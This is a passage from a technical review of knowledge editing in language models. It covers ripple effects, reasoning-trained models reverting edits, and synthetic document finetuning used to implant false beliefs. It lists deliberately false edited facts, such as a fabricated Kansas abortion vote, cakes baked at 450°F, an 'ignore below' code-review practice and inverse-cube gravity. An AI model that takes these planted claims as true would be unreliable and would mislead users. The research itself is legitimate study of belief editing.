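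Edits seem to spread according to how the model stores facts, which need not match how the facts depend on each other. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposed that an edit affects facts stored in overlapping parameters, even if they are unrelated to the edited fact or contradict it. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states that pairs of facts produce before any edit. The more similar the states, the more an edit to one fact disturbed the other, with rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.92 across five editors and three models. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbance, which may have raised the correlations. Still, the result suggests that an edit to Harry's school could leave his house unchanged and disturb an unrelated fact.

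Whether unedited facts lead a model back to the original may depend on how it learned its facts. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial networks of related facts. If a model's internal representations developed a regular algebraic structure for relations, an edit spread correctly to the reverse fact and to other facts that depended on the edited one. Models without that structure became inconsistent after the edit. It is unclear how far this applies to models trained on ordinary text.

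### Which facts should change?

Even a perfect editor would need to know which facts to change, and a counterfactual rarely settles that. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Harry's move to Ilvermorny leaves the same kind of choice:

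| What might have happened | "Harry is in Gryffindor" | "Gryffindor is at Hogwarts" |
|---|---|---|
| Harry only ever attended Ilvermorny | Changes | Stays |
| Gryffindor is a house at Ilvermorny | Stays | Changes |
| Harry transferred from Hogwarts | Was true before the move | Stays |

The first version does best on *ThinkEval*'s two scores. The second lowers Preservation, and the third leaves facts that lead back to Hogwarts, which raises IFR even though the model would be right to say that Harry once studied there. A low IFR is therefore evidence of a good edit only if the edit was meant to produce the first version.

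KnowGIC has a chain for the Bakersfield sound, a style of country music from the United States. It runs from the city of Bakersfield to the San Joaquin Valley, Kern County, California and the United States. If an edit gives the style another country of origin, it makes sense to change the style's city of origin too. But an editing method could lower IFR just as much by making the model forget that California is in the United States.

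In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem by defining an edit's deduction anchor as the facts it holds fixed, and its editing boundary as everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. With an empty anchor, the edit implies almost nothing beyond rewordings of itself. But the anchor can't keep every fact that the edit alone doesn't contradict. For example, Harry's membership of Gryffindor and Gryffindor's place at Hogwarts are each compatible with the edit, but together they contradict it. The anchor must therefore contain some facts and leave out others, and a single triple isn't enough to determine which.

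Liu and colleagues replace the triple with a description of an event. Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to related questions were more certain when its prompt described the event than when it gave only the fact. More certain answers are not necessarily correct, but a tester can check them against the description. Synthetic document finetuning also starts from such a description. For real updates, such as Messi's transfer, the tester can look up what else changed.

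Hase and colleagues avoided the ambiguity with an artificial test. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit, and the edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. No such standard exists for a model trained on ordinary text, so the people testing it have to decide what the edit implies.

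Before making the edit, it's best to write down what is supposed to have happened and mark each fact in the graph as one that should change, one that should stay, or one that the description doesn't settle. For example, a trace that includes "Gustave Eiffel's company built it in Paris" has reverted if the Eiffel Tower is supposed to have always stood in London, but not if it is supposed to have moved there last year, because the sentence would still be true.

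## What happens when reasoning-trained models are edited

*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how the developers of twelve editing methods had tested their work and found that none had used a reasoning-trained model. Most of the evidence since then comes from two 2026 studies. Ren and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, edited a text model, and Huang and colleagues edited Vision-R1, which reasons about images.

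### Direct questions after a single edit

Ren and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on traces from its much larger R1. They edited 100 facts from zsRE one at a time, let the model write freely, and had a judge compare its answers with the edited facts. They ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model also based on Llama-3.1-8B. Each table cell gives the percentage for the ordinary model, then for the reasoning-trained one.

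| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80 → 36 | 71 → 42 | 9 → 18 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 → 43 | 51 → 24 | 10 → 9 |
| MEND | 18 → 36 | 26 → 42 | 12 → 15 |
| WISE | 3 → 8 | 1 → 5 | 3 → 3 |

The reliability of ROME and AlphaEdit, the two strongest editors here, roughly halved. Each score is based on 100 edits, so chance can't explain drops of 40 points. SCR, which retrieves the edited fact and puts it in the prompt, scored 85 percent on the reasoning-trained model, so the model could usually give the edited answer when the fact was in its context.

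Ren and colleagues conclude that weight editing works worse on reasoning-trained models. That holds for ROME and AlphaEdit, but MEND's reliability doubled. ROME's portability also doubled, although fewer than half as many of its edits worked on the direct question. Perhaps, when an edit survived, written steps helped the model get from the edited fact to its consequences. However, the portability gain is only 9 points, and AlphaEdit shows no comparable gain.

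ROME also damaged unrelated answers more than AlphaEdit did. The unedited reasoning-trained model scores only 15.5 percent on locality, apparently because the judge compares its answers with the dataset's rather than with the model's own earlier answers. One ROME edit lowered the score to 3 percent, while AlphaEdit lowered it to 13.5 percent.

On a second dataset of false facts, ROME and AlphaEdit reached about 30 percent reliability, while SCR reached 72 percent. Some of the smaller figures look like copying errors, because WISE has the same locality and portability scores on both datasets, but SCR's lead is too large for that to matter.

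The two models' scores were much closer when the edit was a whole event, such as a tennis player's retirement, and the questions were about its consequences. After AlphaEdit edits, the ordinary model answered 14.6 percent of questions correctly and the reasoning-trained model 14.3 percent. With SCR, they scored 44 and 51 percent respectively. In this test, the reasoning-trained model was no worse at using new information, and may have been slightly better when that information was in its prompt.

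### Many edits, and the effect on mathematics

When Ren and colleagues applied all 100 edits to the same copy of the model, one after another, ROME's reliability fell to 1 percent, and that of RECT, MEND, fine-tuning and a LoRA variant fell to zero. AlphaEdit's reliability was 46 percent and SCR's was 90 percent. ROME also collapsed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not reasoning-trained, falling from 73 percent after 10 edits to 43 percent after 20 and 2 percent after 50.

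They explain the collapse geometrically. A layer's internal states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts the state by cₖ along direction k, its relative size is

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

where σₖ/√n is the typical size of the unedited model's signal in that direction, measured over n samples. The same shift is relatively larger where σₖ is small, and a value above 1 means that the edit outweighs what the direction normally carries. Repeated edits add up and eventually rearrange the directions themselves. After 10 ROME edits, the ten strongest directions in a late layer of the reasoning-trained model still lined up well with the original ones (a cosine of 0.94, where 1 is perfect alignment). After 20 edits the cosine was 0.13. The ordinary model went the same way, from 0.97 to 0.27.

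This account can't be used to predict which edits will do harm. After a single edit to the reasoning-trained model, Rₖ exceeded 1 in more than 99.9 percent of directions in most of the measured layers with both ROME and AlphaEdit, but the two editors had very different effects on mathematics. The unedited model averaged 53.5 percent on five mathematics benchmarks. Ten ROME edits lowered the average to 50.7 percent, and 100 lowered it to zero. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the average was 53.1 percent. Within ten edits, MEND lowered the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 83 percent to zero.

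RECT's average fell to 45.1 percent after ten edits, but most of the drop comes from one benchmark, AMC. Its AMC score of 33.02 is identical to its AIME 2024 score and is probably another copying error, since its other four scores hardly changed.

After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the model solved mathematics problems as well as before but gave the edited answer to fewer than half of the direct questions. This matters for reversion because it shows that the failure is specific to the edited facts and not caused by a general loss of reasoning ability.

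However, AlphaEdit doesn't always preserve mathematical ability. Its safeguard for existing knowledge depends on the sample of text used to build it. *Moir* (2026) compared the usual Wikipedia sample with its own sample on three model families, in runs of up to 20,000 edits. The choice made little difference on Llama 3 and OLMo 2. On Qwen3, a family whose models can reason at length before answering, scores on grade-school mathematics and programming fell almost to zero with the Wikipedia sample but stayed close to the unedited level with the other. After only 100 edits, the two versions scored about the same, which fits what Ren and colleagues saw.

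*Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) also found Qwen3 fragile. After editing with AlphaEdit, Qwen3 scored 30 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25 percent, while the older Qwen2.5 scored 65 percent. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed on questions that combine several edits, and Qwen3 did not do clearly worse than Qwen2.5 on them. MEMIT scored 6 percent on Qwen2.5 and 8 percent on Qwen3, while AlphaEdit scored 9 percent on Qwen2.5 and 6 percent on Qwen3.

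### Traces that begin with the edited answer

Ren and colleagues print four traces from edited copies of the distilled model. Three of them, about Eteocles, Tau Herculis and Kanye West, were discussed earlier as examples of outcomes that are hard to classify. In the fourth, the edit makes Darius III of Persia the spouse of Atreus, a king in Greek myth. The trace opens with "Darius III of Persia" and then describes Atreus as ruler of the Achaemenid Empire, which gives the marriage a setting. The model next writes that Atreus is a Greek name and that it has checked and found no record of such a king, although it had nothing to consult. Its final answer is that there is no verified spouse, and the trace never mentions the original answer, Aerope.

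The trace about Eteocles follows the same pattern. The model describes him as a king of the Franks, which fits Dagobert, his edited father, but then rules out Dagobert as having lived too late. In both traces, the model places the subject in the new object's setting, then rejects the new object because it conflicts with other information it has about that setting.

Ren and colleagues say such traces reflect outdated knowledge, but only one of the four, about a star, returns to the original answer, Hercules. We can't estimate frequencies from four chosen examples, but some of ROME's fall in reliability from 80 to 36 percent probably comes from confusion rather than a return to the original facts.

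The way editors work may explain why all four traces begin with all or part of the edited answer. ROME and its relatives adjust the weights so that the new object becomes the most probable text directly after the question. That position holds the answer in an ordinary model, but the start of the trace in a reasoning-trained one. The edit therefore puts "Dagobert" at the start of the trace, and the model then examines what it has written, as its training rewarded it for doing. If this explanation is right, the edit works as intended but targets the wrong position for this kind of model. A tester could check by writing a neutral opening for the trace, such as "The question is about the father of Eteocles", and letting the model continue. If "Dagobert" then rarely appears, the edit is tied to the position after the question.

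### What the text comparison leaves open

Besides their reasoning, the two models in this comparison also differ in their output limits, which were 50 tokens for the ordinary model and 1,024 for the reasoning-trained one. A short limit protects an edit because the model has no room to contradict itself. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ROME lost 22 points when the model could generate text until it stopped by itself, even without reasoning training. The 80 percent for ROME on Llama-3.1 may therefore overstate how well the edits hold. The longer limit could have the opposite effect if some traces ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. SCR's 85 percent shows that most traces can finish in time when the fact is in the prompt, but a model that keeps returning to a doubtful answer will need more tokens.

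The models also differ in how well the editor's settings suit them. AlphaEdit has a coefficient that penalises large weight changes. When Ren and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10 on Llama-3.1, single-edit reliability fell from 87 to 65 percent, while reliability after the full sequence of edits rose from 37 to 67 percent. One setting can move the score by half the gap between the two models. A setting that works on the ordinary model may be a poor choice for the distilled one.

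This evidence also comes from one small model that learned to reason by imitating reasoning traces, so it doesn't show how a large model trained directly with reinforcement learning would respond.

Testing the same edited model with thinking on and off would settle the matter, but Ren and colleagues don't report that comparison. They edited Qwen3-14B, which can run in either mode, but they used it to check the effect of model size and give only one set of scores. ROME reached 68 percent reliability on that model, which would be impressive only if the model had reasoned at length rather than answering at once.

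Comparisons between separately trained models can mislead. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) measured a conversational quality it calls warm restraint, and reasoning models scored far below chat models. But when reasoning was switched on and off within each of 11 models, it made none significantly worse and improved three. The gap between reasoning and chat models came from other differences between them. Warm restraint is unrelated to edited facts, but comparing a distilled model with its chat relative also means comparing separately trained models.

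A better design already exists for unedited models. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) asks each factual question with thinking off and with thinking on, then sorts the questions into four groups by whether each answer is correct. For an edited model, "correct" would mean the edited answer. The groups would show how many edits thinking undid and how many it rescued, which totals alone cannot. If 75 of 100 edits hold with thinking off and 45 with it on, thinking may have undone 30 edits and rescued none, or undone 50 and rescued 20. In the second case, the rescued edits could help researchers improve editing methods.

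*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports the closest result for edited models. Models edited with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit often answered the direct question correctly but struggled with questions that require reasoning, especially when the evaluation used chain-of-thought. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that written steps tripled ROME's correct answers on GPT-J. GPT-J could hardly answer such questions without steps, so it had more room to improve.

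### Three failures in a model that reasons about images

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark, ReasonEdit-Bench, from an existing set of edits about the subjects of pictures. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash to remove faulty questions and to sort the remaining cases by whether the picture is compatible with the edit or contradicts it. For example, a film poster that reads "Apollo 13" contradicts an edit that renames the film "Primary Colors", and a cartoon contradicts an edit that changes its subject to a real person. This left 1,623 compatible and 1,070 contradicting cases.

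The table shows their results for Vision-R1. Broken outputs are those with repetition loops or garbled text. The last two columns give grounded success on a new photograph of the same subject. LiveEdit routes each question through small added modules.

| Editor | Valid trace format | Broken outputs | Success, compatible picture | Success, contradicting picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 27.5 | 68.7 | 22.4 |
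| LoRA | 0 | 18.5 | 73.4 | 43.2 |
| WISE | 0 | 68.0 | 35.8 | 7.2 |
| GRACE | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LiveEdit | 53.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| IKE (fact in the prompt) | 85.5 | 0.0 | 57.2 | 10.8 |

After editing with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, Vision-R1 never put its trace and answer in the proper marked blocks. Huang and colleagues call this loss of format structural collapse. The term "collapse" suits WISE, which garbled two thirds of the model's outputs, but it exaggerates the effect of the other two methods. After LoRA, about 82 percent of outputs were readable and grounded success was 73 percent. After fine-tuning, 73 percent were readable and grounded success was 69 percent. If the two measurements cover similar questions, nearly every readable output used the edited fact, even without the proper blocks.

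They attribute the lost format to training that strongly rewarded it, which would make it sensitive to any change in the weights. A simpler cause may be that the edits' target is a bare name, so an editor that trains on question and answer pairs also teaches the model to answer without a reasoning trace. Training on a full trace that ends in the edited answer would test this. The table also has no row for the unedited model, so the format rates have no baseline. IKE changes no weights, so its 85.5 percent may be close to the unedited Vision-R1's rate, or its long prompt may have lowered the rate.

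In the second failure, cognitive dissonance, the model discards the edit during reasoning and relies on the picture. In one case, the edit labels a building as Brasenose College, Oxford, while the picture shows the Central Library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City. With IKE, success fell from 57 to 11 percent when the picture contradicted the edit. Describing the new subject in two sentences instead of only naming it raised IKE's success to 73 percent on compatible pictures, but only to 22 percent on contradicting ones.

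The remaining failure, shallow internalization, appears when the question or the picture changes. GRACE is the extreme case. On Qwen2.5-VL, it scored 91 percent on the original question and photograph but 0.2 percent when the question was reworded, because the new input no longer matched the stored one. Reasoning plays little part in this. On LLaVA-1.5, which produces no reasoning trace, GRACE reached only 1 percent on reworded questions. In the text study, its score fell from 31 to 3 percent on the reasoning-trained model and, with the full set of edits, from 60 to 3 percent on the ordinary one.

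### Does the reasoning cause the rejection?

Huang and colleagues argue that models reject edits because they can reason against them. Their three models allow a rough test of this claim. The most useful comparison is between Qwen2.5-VL and Vision-R1, because Vision-R1's developers made it by training Qwen2.5-VL to reason. Each success cell gives the score with a compatible picture, then with a contradicting one. The last column gives edit independence, Huang and colleagues' locality measure, for picture questions.

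| Model | Trained to reason | Success, IKE | Success, LoRA | Independence, IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 99.7, 92.3 | 90.3, 85.1 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | No | 23.7, 6.1 | 92.4, 86.9 | 84.5 |
| Vision-R1 | Yes | 57.2, 10.8 | 73.4, 43.2 | 51.5 |

The claim fails for edits in the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL resisted them more than Vision-R1 on both kinds of picture. Its low scores are unlikely to come from the lack of a reasoning trace, since LLaVA-1.5 has none and scored almost 100 percent. Vision-R1 was also more easily influenced by edits irrelevant to the question, as the last column shows. Reasoning training seems to have made the model give more weight to the text in its prompt, whether or not that text was relevant. LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model, may accept whatever the prompt contains because it is worse at recognising what the picture shows.

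Results on multi-hop questions support the same conclusion. With IKE, all three models reverted to what the picture showed in at least 98.8 percent of chains. This can't be explained by reasoning traces alone, because LLaVA-1.5, one of the three, doesn't produce them.

The LoRA scores give the claim some support. A contradicting picture lowered Vision-R1's score by 30 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by fewer than 6. But Vision-R1 had stopped writing properly formatted traces after LoRA edits, so it's hard to attribute its larger drop to its usual reasoning process. Its training may have made it rely more on pictures in general, or its LoRA edits may have been weaker.

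Part of the problem is that some tests ask models to accept edits that contradict visible evidence. A model that reads "Apollo 13" on a poster has good reason not to call the film "Primary Colors". In a text-only test, only the model's memory contradicts the edit, and models accept the new claim more easily. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested current models on passages that contradicted their stored knowledge. The models adopted the passage's answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose passages make openly counterfactual claims. Deliberately false edits resemble FaithEval's passages more than real updates do, so tests that use them may overstate how often a model would reject a true correction.

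The same experiments found that models were much more likely to keep their stored answer when they mentioned the conflict. This held for every model, though Gemini and Qwen often mentioned the conflict and still adopted the passage's answer. The correlation can't show that writing the objection caused the refusal, because the model may have reached its answer first and then explained it. Gemini and the open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, while Claude did the reverse. Counting rejections only in reasoning traces would therefore undercount them for some models.

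A tester could isolate the effect of the reasoning trace by testing Vision-R1 on the same edits with an empty reasoning block, so that it answers immediately. If its answers still match the picture rather than the edit, the reasoning did not cause the edit to fail.

### Training a model to follow the edit

CRANE, the remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, leaves the weights alone when a new edit arrives. It stores edits outside the model, retrieves the closest one for each question and puts it in the prompt. What it changes beforehand is how the model treats such a prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages:

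1. The model learns from 6,000 example traces that Gemini wrote. In 2,000 of them the picture fits the edit, in 2,000 it contradicts the edit, and in the other 2,000 the edit is irrelevant. The facts differ from those in the test, so the model learns how to handle an edit and not the edits themselves.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight replies to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

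The score in the second stage has three equal parts:

R = R_accuracy + R_format + R_reasoning

The format part is 1 for a well-formed trace and 0 otherwise. The reasoning part is the citation reward described earlier, except that for an irrelevant edit it rewards recognising that the edit doesn't apply. The accuracy part gives full marks if the correct answer appears anywhere in the reply, and otherwise scores the reply's word overlap with the correct answer. The full-marks rule is loose, because "this is not Brasenose College" would get full marks when the edited answer is Brasenose College.

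| Version | Success, compatible | Success, contradicting | Independence, pictures | Edited entity used in chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CRANE | 90.5 | 96.9 | 68.1 | 96.9 |
| Without the reasoning reward | 90.9 | 97.1 | 58.4 | 96.9 |
| Example traces only | 91.2 | 96.9 | 50.1 | 97.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 75.3 | 79.1 | 52.3 | 35.9 |

With the example traces alone, the model followed the edit as often as the full system did. Reinforcement learning mainly taught the model when not to use an edit, raising independence from 50 to 68 percent. The reasoning reward accounts for about half of that gain. Without the example traces, the model still accepted most edits on single questions but used the edited entity in only 36 percent of multi-hop chains.

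CRANE did better when the picture contradicted the edit than when it was compatible with it. Huang and colleagues credit the reward for overriding pictures, but the model did just as well without that reward. Retrieval explains the difference better. The system found the right edit for 97.3 percent of contradicting pictures and 91.6 percent of compatible ones, and the success scores were just below those figures. Once the trained model had the right edit in its prompt, it almost always followed it.

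An irrelevant edit affected about 32 percent of unrelated picture questions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to retrieval, but they report a false retrieval rate of 18.5 percent, which seems to leave at least 13 points unexplained. A stricter retrieval threshold raised independence to 75 percent and lowered success on compatible pictures by 2 points.

On MMEVOKE, a benchmark built from news pictures and Wikipedia subjects, CRANE answered 87 percent of questions correctly when its prompt included the right fact. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL reached 68 percent, far above the 24 and 6 percent it scored with IKE on ReasonEdit-Bench. The scoring differs, since MMEVOKE only checks whether the answer contains the right text. Still, the untrained model seems much more likely to use a supplied fact when the picture doesn't conflict with it.

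CRANE has not been tried on a model already trained to reason. Huang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL instead of Vision-R1 because they expected Vision-R1's existing reasoning habits to conflict with the new training. Their results show that a model can learn to reason from an edit when it learns reasoning and edit handling together, but not that a developer could add edit handling to a finished reasoning model.

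## Testing whether longer thinking undoes the edit

If thinking undoes an edit, a model should return to the original fact more often the longer it thinks. Slocum and colleagues tested this on a reasoning-trained model edited by synthetic document finetuning and found almost no relation between the length of the trace and how often the answer fitted the edited fact. This is evidence against the view that each extra sentence gives the model another chance to revert, but the test covered only six facts and traces of up to about 1,200 tokens, which are short by current standards.

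### Six facts and four ways to lengthen a trace

The model was Qwen3-32B, and the edited facts came from three levels of plausibility:

| Level | Edited facts |
|---|---|
| False recent events | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022; government advisers voted 12–0 in favour of the drug Relyvrio |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane; Antarctic bedrock would rise 15 metres a year after the ice sheet collapsed |
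| Egregious errors | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F; programmers commonly mark code "ignore below", and reviewers then skip it |

Slocum and colleagues lengthened the thinking in four ways:

- They asked the model to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before it answered.
- They asked for increasingly deep and rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They asked it to think aloud for a set time, from five seconds to a full working day.
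- They forced an exact token budget. If a trace ran over, they cut it off, and if the model tried to stop early, they blocked the token that ends the thinking.

Every prompt also told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge conflicted with anything else it knew. The questions were open-ended, and a second language model judged whether each answer fitted the edited fact or the original one. The score excludes ambiguous answers, so a reasoning trace that ended undecided would not count against the edit.

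None of the four methods consistently lowered belief in the edited facts, and the result was similar at each level of plausibility. Longer thinking also had little effect when the model read full descriptions of both versions of the world and had to choose the more likely one. The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that point until it hit the limit.

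In one trace about baking, the model mentions that 350°F is common advice, compares it with 450°F, and chooses 450°F after nearly 1,000 thinking tokens.

The flat result is limited in two ways. Even the shortest condition included the instruction to think critically, so the experiment measures the effect of length but not of scrutiny. It also tested only edits made by synthetic document finetuning. If an AlphaEdit edit to the same model had weakened with longer thinking, we would know that the test can detect this effect.

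### Early statements usually last

Slocum and colleagues also counted how often a trace began with one version of the fact and ended with the other, which happened in at most 10 percent of traces. With egregious facts, most switches went from the edited fact to the original, while with more plausible facts they usually went the other way. Switches in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the count is better evidence of stability than the flat curve alone. For an egregious edit, though, even one trace in ten reverting to the original fact could matter.

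If each restatement carried an independent risk of reversion, as in the earlier repeated-recall calculation, longer traces should have done worse. The results fit better with the model copying its first mention of the fact, so that the first mention largely decides the outcome.

But the model may instead favour 450°F throughout, in which case its opening statement and its answer would agree without one causing the other. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could start the edited model's trace with "Cakes bake at 350°F" and let it continue. If the model usually keeps 350°F, the written statement is steering the answer, whereas if it returns to 450°F, the edit is strong enough to override the text.

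Models tend to keep their early answers in ordinary reasoning too. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in long traces with the final one. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percent. The paper classed reflection as "confirmatory" when it left the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong, and "corrective" when it replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. A long trace about an edited fact may therefore contain a lot of confirmation and few real attempts to reconsider the answer.

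### Telling the model to doubt itself

In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues varied how closely the model was told to scrutinize the edited fact, instead of how long it reasoned. They used 24 facts and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is not trained for reasoning, and compared three ways of supplying an edited fact: synthetic document finetuning, AlphaEdit and a system prompt. The system prompt was the most effective of 20 persuasive versions written by Claude. The researchers then told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles.

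Document-trained models kept most of their edited answers, except on some egregious facts. Prompted models lost many of theirs, and AlphaEdit did poorly both with and without the challenge. On the Kansas vote, the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. The prompted and AlphaEdit models both corrected the claim and answered that voters had defeated the amendment. The AlphaEdit model added that it was not bound by any finetuning.

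This reverses the usual advantage of putting the fact in the prompt. In tests by Ren and colleagues, retrieved facts survived reasoning much better than weight edits, but those tests included no instruction to distrust them. A model can identify a fact in its prompt as supplied information and disregard it when the instructions call for doubt. Models told to pretend that a fact was true also did well on ordinary questions and badly under scrutiny.

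Arguments alone rarely led the document-trained models to give up the edited claim. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out facts that contradicted the edit, the models often replied that the matter required a nuanced understanding and kept both claims. This resembles the invented reconciliations seen in reasoning traces, and a judge should not count it as resolving the contradiction.

A simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the original facts reduced belief in the edited facts substantially, and much more than longer thinking did. The effect was not specific to edited models, since the unedited model moved about as far towards the false version when the search results supported it. A reasoning model that can search while it thinks could therefore lose an edit that would survive thinking alone.

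### How plausibility changes the result

The least plausible edits were the most fragile. One made gravity follow an inverse-cube law:

F = Gm₁m₂/r³

The real law has r² where the edited law has r³. Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter under the real law, but to an eighth under the edited one. The edited model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An edit that holds when the model applies a fact can therefore still fail when the model is asked to question it.

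False events from before the end of the model's training data held up better. They contradict something the model has read, but not its basic knowledge of the world. Dustin Johnson, for example, could have turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Results for later events are harder to interpret. The unedited model often already favoured the false version, so a high score is weak evidence that the edit worked.

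A tester can partly predict whether an edit will succeed before making it. Slocum and colleagues asked the unedited model questions that made it choose between the original fact and the edited one, and measured the probability it gave the edited one. Across the 24 facts, that probability explained about 60 percent of the variation in most of their measures of success. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success much less well.

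Implausible facts also need more training material. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but for egregious facts it kept increasing with more. Cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same number of training steps, lowered belief in the "ignore below" practice from 80 to 50 percent but lowered belief in more plausible facts only slightly. Moving the Eiffel Tower to London would probably count as egregious, so a tester shouldn't assume that results for a little-known drug trial apply to it.

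The choice of facts also matters for the thinking-length experiment, because the six facts it tested did not include gravity or another of the 24 edits, in which 2 + 2 gives different results in different places. Most of the six are hard to check by reasoning alone. For example, a model cannot calculate how Kansas voted, and few models could work out an oven temperature from first principles.

The Antarctic edit is a partial exception, because its numbers are slightly inconsistent. In it, the bedrock rises 15 metres a year and completes 85 percent of a rise of at least 500 metres within 25 years. That would be at least 425 metres, but 15 metres a year for 25 years gives only 375. Still, the experiment largely left out the edits that longer thinking was most likely to expose.

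### Why these edits held when weight edits did not

When Ren and colleagues used AlphaEdit on the distilled reasoning model they tested, the model gave the edited answer to fewer than half of the direct questions. Synthetic document finetuning uses thousands of varied documents instead of a single statement, and it surrounds the fact with a detailed story. In this case, the model was also four times as large.

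Model size is the weakest explanation. Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Belief in the edited facts stayed level or rose with model size, but on open-ended questions it was already high in the small models. AlphaEdit did badly even on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The amount of information in the story can't be the whole explanation either, because Slocum and colleagues broke each story into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to edit them all into the model. Writing many more versions of each claim didn't consistently improve the results.

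The claims were hard to make both clear and short. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it to the other claims. Adding the state, year and subject fixes that, but a longer sentence makes the edit's key depend more on its exact wording. AlphaEdit therefore adds the story to the model as separate associations, whereas document training presents the claims together and in many contexts.

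With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, increasing their variety made the model much better at applying the edited fact to indirectly related questions, but hardly changed its answers to direct ones. The thinking-length experiment used direct questions, so variety may explain why an edit affects answers about distant consequences, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, but not why it persists through a long chain of thought.

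Consistency is a better candidate for explaining why document edits survive long traces. Belief rose substantially when Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor documents to agree more closely with the story and state its claims more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect. In the Harry Potter example, the edited school conflicts with an unedited house, and correct reasoning can expose the contradiction. A consistent set of documents changes the house as well, so a model that checks its answer against related facts finds support for the edit. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments on consistency did not vary the length of thinking.

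### Why self-correction did not restore the original

Thinking models, which are trained to reason, often revise what they have written. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on tasks in mathematics, logic, general knowledge and visual reasoning. Thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55 percent of responses, compared with 3 to 15 percent for models without that training. Among vision-language models with 32 billion parameters, the rates on one mathematics benchmark were 61.3 percent with the training and 11.3 percent without it. Length alone did not explain the gap, although thinking models write more and so have more chances to correct themselves.

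The two studies counted different things, which partly explains why models that habitually correct themselves switched between an edited fact and the original in at most 10 percent of traces. Nyandwi and colleagues counted the revision of any earlier step or claim. By that measure, a model that fixes a multiplication error while estimating a bakery's costs has corrected itself, even if it uses an oven temperature of 450°F throughout without revising it.

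Models also need some sign that a claim is wrong. A model can catch an arithmetic slip by redoing the sum and getting a different result. With an edited fact, it can only recall the fact again from the same edited weights, and if the training documents were consistent, the related facts will agree with it. Ren and colleagues describe some weight edits that left related facts in conflict with the edited one. After one edit, the model rejected Dagobert as Eteocles' father because Dagobert had lived too late, a detail that the edit had not changed.

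Recovery rates fit this explanation. Nyandwi and colleagues measured how often a model reached the right answer despite at least one detected failure in its reasoning. For thinking models, the rate was 40.8 percent on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 but only 16.8 percent on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Both rates were more than twice those of the comparison models. Among traces with a failure, the recovery rate was 39 percentage points higher in those with self-correction. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as subject, so the gap between them is only indirect evidence that factual errors are harder for models to repair than calculation errors.

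Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training does not encourage models to challenge their deeply held beliefs. Training rewards a model for correcting mistakes that lead to wrong answers, and rechecking learned facts would seldom help with that. If developers start rewarding such rechecking, the results for Qwen3-32B may not apply to the resulting models.

### Later results for and against

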